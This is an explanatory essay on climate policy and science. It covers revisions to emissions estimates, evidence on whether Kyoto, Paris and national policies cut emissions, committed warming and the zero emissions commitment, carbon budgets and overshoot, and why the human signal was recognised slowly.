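In November 2025 the Global Carbon Project's *Fossil fuel CO2 emissions hit record high in 2025* (2025) projected fossil emissions of 38.1 billion tonnes for that year. A year later the project forecast that emissions would fall to 38.2 billion tonnes in 2026. Comparing the two projections would wrongly suggest a rise, because the project must since have raised its 2025 estimate above 38.2 billion.

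This is because the project has revised the 2025 figure to 38.4 billion tonnes. It recalculates the whole history for each edition, and the latest one raised its estimates of fossil emissions by about 0.3 billion tonnes a year. Carbon Brief attributes the increase largely to new research that found cement reabsorbs less CO2 than scientists had thought. The revision is about twice as large as the real fall in emissions the project expects for 2026.

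UNEP's yearly reports on the "emissions gap", the difference between where emissions are heading and where they need to be, have the same problem. They cover all greenhouse gases, converting each into the amount of CO2 that would cause the same warming (CO2 equivalent, or CO2e). The 2026 edition raises the estimate for 2024 from the 2025 edition's 57.7 billion tonnes to about 58.5 billion, and gives 58.4 billion for 2025, a very slight fall. Comparing the 2025 estimate with the older one for 2024 would wrongly suggest an increase of more than 1%.

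UNEP also changed its baseline from 2019 emissions, which it used in 2025, to 2025 emissions. A promised 12% cut in one edition would therefore leave a different amount of emissions than a promised 12% cut in the next.

### What UNEP found in October 2026

The fall in emissions in 2025 was too small to mean much. Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026) puts it at 0.16 billion tonnes, while the uncertainty in the total is 5.5 billion tonnes in either direction. Emissions from fossil fuels rose, but those from land use fell by about half a billion tonnes, partly because 2024 had been an exceptional year for wildfires. The climate scientist Rogelj (2026) told readers to wait before drawing conclusions, since land-use emissions swing from year to year.

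Over a decade, emissions fell by a total of 1.8 billion tonnes in 63 countries and rose by a total of 7.2 billion tonnes in 124 others, according to UNEP. The cuts offset only a quarter of the increases.

The new national pledges would reduce global emissions by 11 to 15% between 2025 and 2035 if every government met its pledge. To probably keep warming below 2 °C, emissions would have to fall by 24% by 2035. They would have to fall by 45% to return warming to 1.5 °C by 2100 after exceeding it for some decades.

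Many governments are not on course to keep their pledges. Rogelj writes that countries on track have typically set targets weaker than current trends would deliver. According to Tandon and Keating, Russia and Turkey will probably emit less than their pledges allow, while Britain and Canada are likely to miss theirs. A country can meet a weak enough pledge without doing more than it would have done anyway, so meeting its pledge would not make Russia a climate leader.

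UNEP expects warming of 2.6 °C this century if governments carry out their pledges, according to Al-Monitor's *World falling 'dangerously short' on climate action* (2026). Under current policies, it expects 2.8 °C, according to Desdemona Despair. The projections are close because the pledges add little to existing policy.

The 2025 report had projected warming of 2.3 to 2.5 °C under countries' pledges, so the outlook seems to have worsened, partly because the United States left the Paris Agreement. The 2025 report still counted the American pledge because the withdrawal was not yet complete, but UNEP warned that losing it would add 0.1 °C.

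A year earlier, UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025) had lowered its projection of warming under current policies from 3.1 to 2.8 °C and under pledges from 2.6–2.8 to 2.3–2.5 °C, but 0.1 °C of that improvement also came from changes in method. A difference of 0.1 or 0.2 °C between two editions is weak evidence that governments did anything different.

### Did Kyoto reduce emissions?

All 36 countries that took full part in Kyoto's first period complied with it. Igor Shishlov, Romain Morel and Valentin Bellassen checked the final accounts in *Compliance of the Parties to the Kyoto Protocol in the first commitment period* (2016). Only nine countries exceeded their emissions targets, and they covered the excess by buying allowances or credits. Together, the 36 emitted about 2.4 billion tonnes of CO2e a year less than their targets allowed.

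The surplus is less impressive than it sounds, because Shishlov and his colleagues attribute about 2.2 billion tonnes of it to "hot air", the spare allowances of former Soviet bloc countries. Those countries' targets were measured against 1990 emissions, just before their heavy industry collapsed, so most of them could meet the targets without a climate policy. The Kyoto targets were so loose overall that the participating countries would still have complied as a group if the United States and Canada had taken part and made no extra effort.

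To find out whether Kyoto changed emissions, researchers have to estimate what they would have been without it. Comparing members with non-members would be misleading, because a government that expects falling emissions has more reason to accept a target. Rahel Aichele and Gabriel Felbermayr dealt with this in *Kyoto and the carbon footprint of nations* (2012) by using membership of the International Criminal Court. Countries that join one international treaty tend to join others, but joining a war crimes court should not itself affect how much coal a country burns. If countries that belong to the court have lower emissions, Kyoto is a plausible reason.

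Aichele and Felbermayr studied 40 countries from 1995 to 2007 and found that a Kyoto commitment reduced emissions inside a country's borders by about 7%. It did not reduce the country's carbon footprint, which also counts the emissions from making its imports. The ratio of imported to domestic emissions had risen by about 14 percentage points. Economists call this carbon leakage. For example, when a steel plant closes in a country with a target and a plant elsewhere makes the steel instead, global emissions do not fall. Aichele and Felbermayr concluded that Kyoto had at best no effect on world emissions.

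Nada Maamoun was more positive in *The Kyoto protocol* (2019). She compared countries that had Kyoto targets with countries that didn't, which she chose and weighted so that their past emissions followed a similar path. Emissions in the countries with targets were about 7% lower than this comparison predicted.

Despite their different conclusions, both papers find a domestic reduction of about 7%. Maamoun's estimate, however, counts the emissions of a factory that moves abroad as a saving, so Aichele and Felbermayr's measure is more useful for judging the effect on the climate. But their data stop in 2007, before the targets applied, and their method depends on the assumption about the court. They also studied years in which China was joining world trade and its exports were booming, so some of the extra imports may not have been a response to Kyoto.

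Even if there was no leakage, the effect was small. Countries with active targets produced roughly a quarter of the world's emissions, so a 7% reduction in their emissions was less than 2% of the world total. World emissions grew by more than that in an average year between 1997 and 2005.

### Which national policies worked?

The evidence is better for domestic policies. In *Climate policies that achieved major emission reductions* (2024), Annika Stechemesser and colleagues examined 1,500 policies that 41 countries introduced between 1998 and 2022. They first looked for cases where one sector's emissions in one country dropped suddenly and changes in income and population could not explain the drop. Then they checked which policies had started around that time.

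Researchers found 63 successful cases, which together cut emissions by between 0.6 and 1.8 billion tonnes of CO2. Most involved several policies at once. Bans and subsidies often worked much better alongside a tax or another price on emissions. Britain's move away from coal power, for example, came with a minimum carbon price for power stations.

The method can detect only large, abrupt drops in emissions, so the study does not show that only 63 of the 1,500 policies worked. A subsidy that makes solar panels a little cheaper every year for twenty years would not produce such a drop, but it might matter more than all 63. The study is better evidence of which policy combinations can cut emissions quickly than of how much climate policy has achieved overall.

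Niklas Döbbeling-Hildebrandt and colleagues reached a similar result for carbon prices in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of ex-post evaluations on the effectiveness of carbon pricing* (2024). They pooled earlier evaluations of 21 schemes and found that at least 17 had reduced emissions, mostly by 5 to 21%. After they corrected for journals' tendency to publish positive results, the range was 4 to 15%. These cuts are worthwhile, but reaching net zero requires much larger ones.

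Leakage is also a weaker objection to recent national declines than it was to Kyoto. In *Drivers of declining CO2 emissions in 18 developed economies* (2019), Corinne Le Quéré and colleagues found that emissions fell in all 18 between 2005 and 2015, and that they also fell when imports were counted. The main reasons were a smaller share of fossil fuels in the energy supply and lower energy use. Slow economic growth after the financial crisis explains some of the lower energy use, so policy did not cause all of the decline.

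Le Quéré's newest analysis, published with the 2026 carbon budget, estimates that the worldwide growth of solar power, wind power and electric vehicles will avoid about 0.5 billion tonnes of additional CO2 in 2026. That offsets about two-thirds of what rising energy demand would otherwise have added. China, also the largest emitter, accounts for half of the avoided emissions.

### Has the response partly worked?

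There is a good case that the Paris Agreement has made a difference. According to UNEP, governments' policies pointed to warming of just below 4 °C this century when they adopted the agreement, and today's policies point to 2.8 °C. In its 2025 report, UNEP called the agreement "pivotal" to the lower projections. A difference of more than 1 °C would spare people a great deal of harm. Since 2015, solar and wind power have also grown faster than even the most optimistic forecasts, while fossil fuel use has grown more slowly than forecasters expected.

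*Warming Projections Global Update* (2026), from the independent research groups that run Climate Action Tracker, is much less encouraging. It projects 2.7 °C of warming by 2100 under current policies, up from 2.6 °C in the tracker's assessments from 2021 to 2024. According to the tracker, government action has essentially stalled for five years, with good and bad policies cancelling each other out. Its figures are middle estimates, whereas UNEP gives a level that warming has a two-in-three chance of staying below, so the two series should not be compared directly. Both could still be right about the trend, because most of the improvement since 2015 may have come in the first half of the period, and UNEP's drop from 3.1 to 2.8 °C in 2025 partly reflected new methods.

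It is also unclear how much of the improvement Paris caused. Germany's subsidies for solar power and China's build-up of solar factories both began years before 2015, and both countries saw a business opportunity without needing a treaty. The agreement may have helped by convincing investors that more climate policy was coming, but this is very hard to test. Maamoun could compare Kyoto's members with countries that had no targets, but nearly every country joined Paris, so there is no large group outside it to use as a comparison.

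National policies and cheaper technology have probably slowed the growth of emissions. Kyoto probably contributed little, and it is uncertain how much Paris has contributed. The lower projections also depend on governments keeping their policies for decades. UNEP's estimate of American emissions in 2030 rose by a billion tonnes between its 2024 and 2025 reports, mainly because the United States had reversed its policies.

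## How much warming and how many emissions are already committed when action begins?

If people stopped emitting CO2 today, the world would probably stay about as warm as it is now for the next few decades. Claims that much more warming is already "committed" or "in the pipeline" can refer to several different things. Some of that warming would happen only if CO2 stayed at today's level, which would require continued emissions. Cleaner air would add some warming that pollution now masks, and the sea would keep rising for centuries. Existing power stations, cars and furnaces will also keep emitting unless their owners retire them early, but that commitment is economic and governments can break it.

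### If CO2 stayed at today's level

The world has not finished warming in response to the greenhouse gases already in the air. Scientists can tell from the Earth's energy imbalance, the difference between the energy the planet absorbs from the sun and the energy it sends back to space. Forster and colleagues estimate the imbalance at 1.04 watts per square metre for 2006 to 2025, more than double the 0.40 for 1976 to 1995. About nine-tenths of the surplus heat goes into the ocean. Human-caused warming reached 1.37 °C in 2025 and is increasing by 0.27 °C a decade.

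If the composition of the atmosphere stayed as it is, the surface would keep warming until the Earth emitted as much energy as it absorbed. If a doubling of CO2 adds 3.7 watts per square metre and eventually causes 3 °C of warming, each watt per square metre causes about 0.8 °C. An imbalance of about one watt per square metre therefore implies roughly another 0.8 °C, much of it spread over centuries, which would bring total warming to a little over 2 °C.

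More careful calculations give a similar answer. *Considerations of Earth climate sensitivity based on peculiarities of planetary heat capacity* (2025) cites Zhou and colleagues, whose estimate of total warming at constant present-day forcing rose from 1.31 °C to over 2 °C once they accounted for uneven ocean warming. Parts of the eastern Pacific and the Southern Ocean have warmed little in recent decades. This favours low clouds, which reflect sunlight, and has probably held back global warming for a while.

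This warming is avoidable, because CO2 would stay at today's level only if people kept emitting it, at first at about half the current rate.

### If emissions stopped

The zero emissions commitment (ZEC) is the further warming or cooling after net CO2 emissions reach zero. It is small because the cooling from falling CO2 roughly offsets the warming that the ocean had delayed. The ocean delays warming because its deep water absorbs heat from the surface. As the deep water warms, it absorbs less, and more heat stays near the surface.

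Sanderson, Sandstad and colleagues, in *Decomposition of the Zero Emissions Commitment* (2026), measured both effects by fitting a simple model to ten large climate models. On average, fifty years after emissions stop, the ocean effect has added 0.22 °C and the fall in CO2 has taken away 0.23 °C. The two effects cancel less exactly in individual models, eight of which cool slightly while two warm. The ocean effect also varies more than twice as much between models as the effect of falling CO2.

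The IPCC's best estimate of the zero emissions commitment (ZEC) is zero. *The Zero Emissions Commitment and climate stabilization* (Palazzo Corner et al., 2023) reports that the IPCC sees at least a two-in-three chance that, if emissions stopped at about 2 °C of warming, the temperature would change by less than 0.3 °C in either direction over 50 years, or less than 15% of the warming already reached. The IPCC had low confidence in whether the ZEC is positive or negative, and it gave no estimate for longer periods. In some models the temperature falls for a century and then starts to rise again.

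The IPCC's range relies mainly on experiments in which emissions grew to 1.5 to 2 times today's level and then stopped abruptly. *flat10MIP* (Sanderson, Brovkin and colleagues, 2025) used emissions closer to the real ones. Each model received 10 billion tonnes of carbon a year (about 37 billion tonnes of CO2) for a century, and then none. Temperatures stayed roughly level afterwards. Over the 50 years after emissions stopped, they rose or fell by about 30% less on average than in the older experiments, probably because the land and ocean had had more time to adjust before emissions stopped.

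In *Projected global temperature changes after net zero are small but significant* (2024), Alexander Borowiak and colleagues compared natural variability with the temperature changes that models project after emissions stop. In most models, the change was small but too large to be chance.

The zero emissions commitment (ZEC) also matters for the carbon budget, because the usual budgets assume it is zero. If the ZEC were 15% of total warming at 1.5 °C, it would be about 0.2 °C, as much as 450 billion tonnes of CO2 would cause. That is about three times the remaining budget for 1.5 °C, so the limit could already be out of reach if the ZEC is positive, or the budget could be much larger than the published figure if it is negative.

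### Hansen's ten degrees

The climate scientist James Hansen thinks the world is heading for far more warming than the IPCC expects. In *Target atmospheric CO2* (2008), he and his colleagues calculated that 0.6 °C of warming was still to come because the ocean heats up slowly. Another 1.4 °C would follow much more slowly as ice sheets shrank and vegetation changed, leaving a darker surface that absorbs more sunlight.

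Their later estimate is much higher. *Global warming in the pipeline* (2023) uses the temperature difference between ice ages and warm periods to estimate that doubling CO2 causes 4.8 ± 1.2 °C of warming. When they included slow changes in ice and vegetation, they concluded that today's greenhouse gases would eventually warm the world by 10 °C, or by 8 °C if today's cooling pollution remained.

The climate scientist Michael Mann replied that the ZEC is zero in the latest models, so warming stops when carbon emissions do. This does not rebut the 10 °C figure, because Hansen and his colleagues do not claim that the world is committed to that much warming. They write in their abstract that a rapid phase-out of emissions would prevent most of it. The journal's *Editorial on Hansen et al. ‘Global warming in the pipeline’* likewise describes warming that would unfold over many centuries if emissions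 were not phased out quickly. Someone who read only the title of Hansen's paper, however, could easily think the warming was already committed.

A higher climate sensitivity would do little to upset the cancellation after net zero. Sanderson and colleagues (2026) asked what would happen if the share of the eventual warming that has already appeared were a tenth smaller than models assume. The warming still to come at a constant concentration would grow by about 0.5 °C, but the ZEC over 50 years would grow by only about 0.05 °C, because the extra warming arrives slowly and CO2 falls in the meantime.

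Hansen and the IPCC disagree about how sensitive the climate is, and the recent record partly supports each side. The Open University's *The disagreement between two climate scientists that will decide our future*, written during the last El Niño, reports that Hansen expected cleaner shipping fuel to add as much as 0.5 °C more than the IPCC's models predicted. That would have taken warming close to 2 °C within about a year. Warming instead reached 1.51 °C in 2024 and fell to 1.39 °C in 2025.

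However, Forster, Rosen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Guest post*, a Carbon Brief article, that the energy imbalance has grown faster than models projected. Models that warm by more than 2.5 °C per doubling of CO2 reproduce that growth best. This is good evidence against a very low sensitivity, but it doesn't show that sensitivity is as high as 4.8 °C.

### The cooling that pollution provides

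Burning coal and heavy oil releases sulphur dioxide as well as CO2. The sulphur dioxide forms aerosols, tiny particles that reflect sunlight and brighten clouds. Rain washes the aerosols out of the air within days or weeks, while much of the CO2 stays for centuries. When a coal plant closes, its cooling effect ends almost immediately, but the warming from its past CO2 remains.

Forster and colleagues estimate that greenhouse gases alone would have warmed the world by more than 1.6 °C by 2025. Aerosols and other human influences offset over 0.2 °C of that warming. The size of this offset is uncertain because the cooling effect of aerosols could be anywhere from 0.4 to 1.6 watts per square metre.

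Some of the cooling from aerosols has already disappeared. A rule on shipping fuel that took effect in January 2020 cut international shipping's sulphur dioxide emissions from 10.4 million tonnes to 2.0 million in a single year. Forster and colleagues estimate that falling sulphur emissions worldwide have added about 0.1 watts per square metre of radiative forcing since 2020. They also consider the loss of aerosols the main reason human-caused warming has sped up since the 2000s.

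Keeping the pollution would be a bad way to limit warming because it harms people's health now. Cutting methane is a better way to offset the lost cooling. Methane breaks down in about a decade, so its warming fades soon after emissions fall. The published carbon budgets assume that methane emissions fall by about half between 2020 and 2050 while sulphur emissions fall by about 80%. Under those assumptions, emissions other than CO2 still add another 0.1 °C. Depending on how these other emissions change, the budget could be about 200 billion tonnes larger or smaller, a difference greater than the entire budget for 1.5 °C.

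### Centuries of rising seas

Sea level would keep rising after surface warming stopped, because it has no cancellation like the one that holds the temperature steady. Water expands as it warms, and the deep ocean would go on warming for centuries. Ice sheets also take centuries or longer to adjust to a warmer climate. The sea has risen by 23 centimetres since 1901, and Forster and colleagues report that the rate has more than doubled, from 1.69 millimetres a year in 1976–1995 to 3.67 in 2006–2025.

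For each degree of warming, Palazzo Corner and colleagues expect about 0.6 metres of sea-level rise after a century, 4 metres after 2,000 years and 7 metres after 10,000. At 1.5 °C, that would mean 6 metres in 2,000 years. The IPCC's figure for the same warming and period is 2 to 3 metres, so the long-term number is very uncertain. But either rise would substantially change coastlines, and most of it would come after the people who caused it had died.

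### Why success would be hard to see

Even a very successful cut in emissions would take a long time to show up in the temperature. If CO2 emissions started to fall by 5% a year, the first year's cut would prevent about 0.001 °C of warming, assuming 0.45 °C per 1,000 billion tonnes. After ten years the world would be about 0.05 °C cooler than if emissions had stayed level, and after twenty years about 0.15 °C cooler. By comparison, the global temperature fell by 0.12 °C between 2024 and 2025, mainly because El Niño had ended.

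In *Delayed emergence of a global temperature response after emission mitigation* (2020), Bjørn Samset and colleagues calculated how long emission cuts would take to have a clear effect on global temperature. They simulated strong cuts starting in 2020, added realistic natural variability, and looked for the year in which the temperature differed clearly from a path with weaker policies. The difference would have been clear by about 2033 if all CO2 emissions had stopped at once in 2020, and by the mid-2040s if they had been cut by 5% a year.

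The loss of aerosols could make the wait longer. When a country closes its coal plants, it loses the cooling effect of their aerosols first and gets most of the benefit from lower CO2 later, so warming might even speed up for a few years.

Governments can find out whether a policy works within a year or two by measuring emissions rather than temperature. But a politician who promises voters a cooler climate in return for higher fuel prices will have left office long before anyone can measure the effect on temperature.

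### Machines that already exist

Carbon lock-in is the way existing power plants, vehicles, rules and habits keep emissions going after better options exist. Gregory Unruh introduced the idea in *Understanding carbon lock-in* (2000) to explain why cleaner technologies spread slowly even when they seemed worth adopting. He argued that technologies and institutions develop together and strengthen each other.

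Cars, for example, became cheaper as manufacturers built more of them and learned from experience. More cars justified more roads and filling stations, which made cars more useful. Governments set up highway agencies and paid for them with fuel taxes, and families bought houses that they could reach only by car. By then, even a technically better rival had to compete with all of this.

Unruh's account explains a lot about transport and heating. It works less well for solar power, which has spread very quickly, partly because solar farms can use the existing electricity grid. Electric cars also use roads built for petrol cars. Lock-in seems weakest where a new technology can use the existing network and replace only the part that burns fuel.

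In *Committed emissions from existing energy infrastructure jeopardize 1.5 °C climate target* (2019), Dan Tong and colleagues estimated that equipment in use in 2018 would emit 658 billion tonnes of CO2 over the rest of its life. They counted power plants, factories, vehicles and appliances, and assumed that all of them would run for as long and as hard as similar equipment had in the past. More than half of the emissions would come from power plants, and about two-fifths from China, where many plants were still young. Power plants then planned or under construction would add another 188 billion tonnes.

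The result depends heavily on how long people keep their machines and how much they use them. With other assumptions, Tong and colleagues' estimates ranged from 226 to 1,479 billion tonnes. The IPCC's 2022 assessment gives almost the same central estimate, 660 billion tonnes, with a narrower range of 460 to 890 billion.

Kelly Trout and colleagues estimated committed emissions from the supply side in *Existing fossil fuel extraction would warm the world beyond 1.5 °C* (2022). They counted the fuel in oil fields, gas fields and coal mines that companies had already developed, and found that burning all of it would release 936 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide. This was more fuel than existing machines were likely to burn, so the fuel's owners had a reason to want more machines.

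### The price of waiting

The remaining carbon budget determines how fast emissions must fall. Forster and colleagues start with the 1.5 °C limit and subtract the 1.24 °C of human-caused warming averaged over 2016 to 2025 and the 0.10 °C they expect from other gases and aerosols. That leaves 0.16 °C for CO2. At 0.45 °C per 1,000 billion tonnes, this allows about 360 billion tonnes from the middle of that decade. People have already emitted 213 billion of it, and thawing permafrost and similar effects reduce the budget by another 7 billion. The published result is 130 billion tonnes from the start of 2026, slightly less than these rounded figures give.

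CSIRO, reporting the Global Carbon Budget, puts the remaining budget at 150 billion tonnes of CO2 for an even chance of limiting warming to 1.5 °C, 510 billion for 1.7 °C and 1,035 billion for 2 °C. The difference between 130 and 150 billion tonnes is only about half a year of emissions.

Now suppose emissions start at E tonnes a year and fall at a constant rate r. The total that people will ever emit from then on is

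∫₀^∞ E e^(−rt) dt = E / r

To stay within a budget B, this total must equal B, so r = E / B. At 43.3 billion tonnes a year, emissions would have to fall by 4.2% a year for 2 °C (43.3 / 1,035), by 8.5% for 1.7 °C and by 29% for 1.5 °C. These are continuous rates, so the 29% is a fall of about 25% from one year to the next.

The same calculation shows how much easier an earlier start would have been. From 2000 to 2026 people emitted roughly 1,040 billion tonnes of CO2, about 900 billion of it from fossil fuels. Adding the total to today's budgets gives the budgets at the start of 2000, when yearly emissions were about 30 billion tonnes. The table also includes 1980, the year after Charney's group reported. The 1980 figures are rougher because land-use emissions were even less certain then.

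| Cuts begin | Yearly CO2 emissions (billion tonnes) | Budget for 1.5 °C | Required fall per year | Budget for 2 °C | Required fall per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | about 25 | about 1,730 | 1.4% | about 2,610 | 1.0% |
| 2000 | about 30 | about 1,190 | 2.5% | about 2,070 | 1.5% |
| 2027 | 43.3 | 150 | 29% | 1,035 | 4.2% |

Delay has made the required emissions cuts steeper, because emissions have grown while the remaining carbon budget has shrunk. The required rate also rises faster the longer people wait. If emissions stay at today's level for another five years, the annual cut needed to limit warming to 2 °C rises from 4.2% to 5.3%, and after ten years it reaches 7.2%.

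Fossil emissions fell by more than 4.2% in the pandemic year, but then grew again. Staying below 2 °C would require them to fall by 4.2% every year for decades, halving about every 17 years. That is very hard but imaginable. A fall of 29% a year would halve them every two and a half years, and no government knows how to do that without wrecking its economy.

The formula assumes that emissions start falling at the full rate on the first day. Real declines build up gradually, so they have to be steeper later. The formula also leaves out removing CO2 from the air, which would allow a slower fall.

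In 2018 fossil emissions were about 37 billion tonnes, and the equipment in use that year was set to emit another 658 billion. Dividing the first figure by the second gives a fall of between 5 and 6% a year. So if nobody had built another machine that burns fossil fuel, and every existing one had run for its normal life, emissions would have fallen faster than the 4.2% a year now needed for 2 °C. The existing machines alone did not lock in more than 2 °C of warming, and the construction of new ones was the bigger problem for that limit. To meet 1.5 °C, owners would have to scrap much of their existing equipment.

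The new national pledges would cut greenhouse gas emissions by 1.2 to 1.6% a year. That rate would have been about right for limiting warming to 2 °C if the cuts had begun in 2000.

### Going over 1.5 °C and coming back

UNEP concluded in October 2026 that the world can no longer meet the 1.5 °C warming limit without first exceeding it by more than 0.1 °C. Climate scientists call it overshoot when warming passes a limit for some decades and people then bring it back down. Even with a very fast response, warming would now peak at 1.7 to 1.8 °C around the middle of the century, according to Carbon Brief. JPI Climate's *10 Years after the Paris Agreement* (2026) reports that the lowest peak in the updated scenarios is about 1.7 °C.

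Warming is close to the Paris Agreement's 1.5 °C limit. The World Meteorological Organization sees a 75% chance that average warming for 2026 to 2030 will exceed 1.5 °C, according to the Red Cross Red Crescent Climate Centre. That would not formally break the limit, which scientists judge by warming over about two decades, but Forster and colleagues expect human-caused warming to reach 1.5 °C around 2030.

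UNEP's summary, as reposted by Desdemona Despair, gives the cuts in greenhouse gas emissions that each path requires.

| Path | Cut by 2030 | Cut by 2035 | Cut by 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest overshoot, back to 1.5 °C by 2100 | 18% | 45% | 69% |
| Staying below 2 °C | 11% | 24% | 37% |
| New national pledges, if governments keep them | 5–8% | 11–15% | – |

The path that overshoots 1.5 °C the least requires emissions to fall by an average of 5.7% a year until 2035, relative to 2025, and CO2 emissions to reach net zero by about 2050. It has a two-in-three chance of keeping peak warming to 1.7–1.8 °C, but only about an even chance of returning warming to 1.5 °C by 2100. It assumes that rapid cuts began in 2025, which they did not. UNEP calculates that every five years of emissions at the current level adds about 0.1 °C to the peak.

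To bring warming back down, people would have to take about 320 billion tonnes of CO2 out of the air this century and store it permanently. They could plant forests, burn plants for energy and bury the CO2, or filter it directly from the air. People now remove about 2 billion tonnes a year, nearly all of it by planting and managing forests. Newer methods remove only about a million tonnes a year. If most of the 320 billion tonnes were removed after 2050, people would have to remove more than 6 billion tonnes a year for half a century.

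Even removing 320 billion tonnes of CO2 might not be enough to return to 1.5 °C. PBL's *UNEP Emissions Gap report 2025* (2025) estimates that reversing each 0.1 °C of warming would require removing about five years of current CO2 emissions, or a little over 200 billion tonnes. At that rate, removing 320 billion tonnes would lower the temperature by only about 0.15 °C, but returning from 1.7 or 1.8 °C to 1.5 °C requires a drop of 0.2 or 0.3 °C. Lower methane emissions could provide some of the remaining cooling. Part of the gap may also be an artefact, because UNEP uses different probabilities for the two temperatures: a two-in-three chance of staying below the peak, but an even chance of returning to 1.5 °C.

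In a separate report on overshoot, UNEP found that even optimistic growth in CO2 removal would lower the temperature by no more than a few tenths of a degree this century, according to Argus Media. Eos' *The World Will Overshoot 1.5°C and Must Now Remove Carbon* adds that returning to 1.5 °C this century becomes increasingly difficult if warming peaks above 1.8 °C. Under present policies, warming will go well past 1.8 °C.

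The climate may also not cool as readily as it warmed. In another flat10MIP experiment, simulated CO2 emissions gradually fell to zero, and all the emitted CO2 was then removed over the following 150 years. During the removal, most temperatures stayed within about 10% of what the straight-line rule predicts. By the end, however, the models ranged from 0.5 °C warmer to 0.7 °C cooler than before the experiment. Two of the three simple models that the IPCC uses to judge emission scenarios cooled more readily than any of the full climate models, so warming may be harder to reverse than plans based on those simple models suggest.

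Sea level also would not fall back along with the temperature. Ice sheets that lose ice during the warm decades would take far longer to regrow, so seas would stay higher along the coasts for centuries even if the temperature overshot its target and then returned to it.

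## Was the problem recognised too slowly?

Governments had a sound warning in 1979, and emissions have still not begun a sustained fall. Perhaps too few people took the warning seriously for too long. Scientists could forecast the warming well before they could detect it. After they detected it, many people still misunderstood how urgent it was. People who want action also tend to think most of their neighbours don't. These failures of recognition explain much of the delay up to the early 1990s, but much less of it since.

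### Finding the human signal

The climate also varies naturally. El Niño can warm the world for a year, and a large volcanic eruption can cool it for two. To show that people caused a warming trend, scientists have to show that it is larger than natural variation would produce by chance (detection) and then work out what caused it (attribution).

A rise in the global average temperature is weak evidence of its cause, because a brighter sun would raise it too. Scientists therefore also look at the pattern of change. Extra CO2 warms the lower atmosphere but cools the stratosphere, the layer between about 15 and 50 kilometres up, whereas a brighter sun would warm both. Scientists calculate such a pattern, called a fingerprint, with a climate model and compare it with measured temperatures. In *Towards the detection and attribution of an anthropogenic effect on climate*, Santer describes the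 usual test as a search for a long-term increase in the resemblance between the fingerprint and the measurements. If the resemblance grows more than it does in model runs without human influence, chance is an unlikely explanation.

The German physicist Klaus Hasselmann worked out the statistics for this in the late 1970s, but climate scientists took about another 15 years to use them. According to the Max Planck Society's *The human imprint in meteorological background noise*, this was partly because the original paper was incomprehensible, as Hasselmann admitted. He rewrote it in the early 1990s.

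In 1990 the IPCC could not yet say that people had caused the warming of 0.3 to 0.6 °C over the previous hundred years. In the chapter on this question, *Detection of the Greenhouse Effect in the Observations*, Wigley and Barnett calculated that if proof required another 0.5 °C of warming, it would arrive between 2002 and 2047 (quoted in Reason's *Climate Sensitivity*). They added that strict controls on emissions could delay it further, so a successful policy might have postponed the proof that it was needed.

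Partial proof came sooner. The IPCC's *Working Group I*, the scientific volume of its 2001 assessment, lists three advances that scientists had made by 1995. They had begun to include sulphate pollution and ozone loss in their models. They had also run models for many simulated centuries without outside influences, to learn how much the climate varies by itself, and had started to compare patterns of change instead of relying on global averages.

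In November 1995 government delegates met in Madrid to approve the IPCC's summary of the evidence, and argued over one sentence until after midnight. According to Weart's *Madrid 1995*, pressure from Saudi Arabia led them to write of the "balance" of evidence instead of its weight. They also chose "suggests" over a stronger verb, and called the human influence "discernible" where the first draft had said "appreciable". Researchers at Hasselmann's institute were already 95% sure that rising CO2 was causing the warming. But the caution also reflected scientists' real doubts about the size of natural variability and the effect of pollution.

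With better instruments, scientists could have detected human influence on the climate much earlier. In *Human influence on climate detectable in the late 19th century*, Santer, Solomon and colleagues (2025) asked when it would have been detectable if scientists had had today's satellites and sensors in 1860. They explain in Scientific American's *A Thought Experiment Reveals the Fingerprints of Climate Change Came Early* that the cooling of the stratosphere would have stood out by 1885, although CO2 had risen by less than 10 parts per million. The warming of the lower atmosphere, where people live, would not have stood out until after 1950. Satellites began monitoring these temperatures only in the late 1970s. The estimates depend on climate models simulating natural variability correctly.

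Governments signed the climate convention three years before Madrid, so the lack of proof did not prevent the first treaty. It may have weakened the treaty, since opponents of binding cuts could point out that the IPCC had not yet attributed the warming to people. Kyoto's binding targets followed two years after Madrid, which is fairly quick for a treaty. This suggests that detection mattered to governments, but also that slow detection cannot explain much of the delay after 1997.

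Some officials still dispute the evidence. A recent US Department of Energy report questioned the fingerprint in the stratosphere. Santer, Solomon and colleagues (2026) replied in *Modeled and Observed Stratospheric Temperature Changes* that satellite data show it with high confidence.

### Why waiting seemed safe

People who accept that CO2 is warming the planet can still badly misjudge how soon they need to act. In *Understanding Public Complacency About Climate Change*, Sterman and Booth Sweeney (2007) asked graduate students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to draw the emissions that would make the amount of CO2 in the air rise and then level off.

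Emissions at the time were about twice as large as natural removal. The concentration levels off only when the two are equal, so the correct drawing shows the gap between them closing. Most of the students thought the concentration could level off while emissions stayed above removal. An easy way to make this mistake is to give both curves the same shape, with emissions levelling off when the concentration does. But if emissions level off above removal, the concentration keeps rising, just as a bathtub keeps filling when water runs in faster than it drains.

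The mistake makes waiting look almost harmless. If CO2 in the air rose and fell with emissions, governments could wait until the damage became serious, then freeze emissions and stop the problem from growing. In reality, CO2 would keep accumulating, and the ocean's delayed warming would add to the problem. Sterman and Booth Sweeney point out that most Americans in surveys thought climate change was a serious risk but also thought that large cuts could wait for more evidence of harm. Those opinions are consistent if the harm can be reversed quickly.

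The experiment is good evidence that intelligent people get this wrong, but weaker evidence that the error caused bad policy. Sterman and Booth Sweeney say only that it may explain low public support better than impatience or scientific uncertainty does. A voter who draws the curve correctly may still refuse to pay more for petrol. Ministers also had advisers who understood the arithmetic, as the National Academy's 1977 report shows. But ministers depend on voters, and *Communicating Climate Change Risks in a Skeptical World* (Sterman, 2011) calls risk communication a "major bottleneck" between climate science and policy.

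### How quickly strange weather becomes normal

People might instead notice the warming themselves. In *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception*, Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019) examined how long unusual weather stays worth talking about. They collected 2.18 billion tweets posted in the continental United States between March 2014 and November 2016, and counted how many from each county mentioned the weather each week. They compared these counts with the week's temperature, the local average for the 1980s and the temperatures of the previous 15 years.

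People tweeted more about weather that was unusual for the place and season, but they stopped remarking on unusual cold after more than five years of it at the same time of year. They seemed to get used to humid heat even faster, although that estimate is less precise. People appeared to judge the weather against what they had experienced two to eight years earlier.

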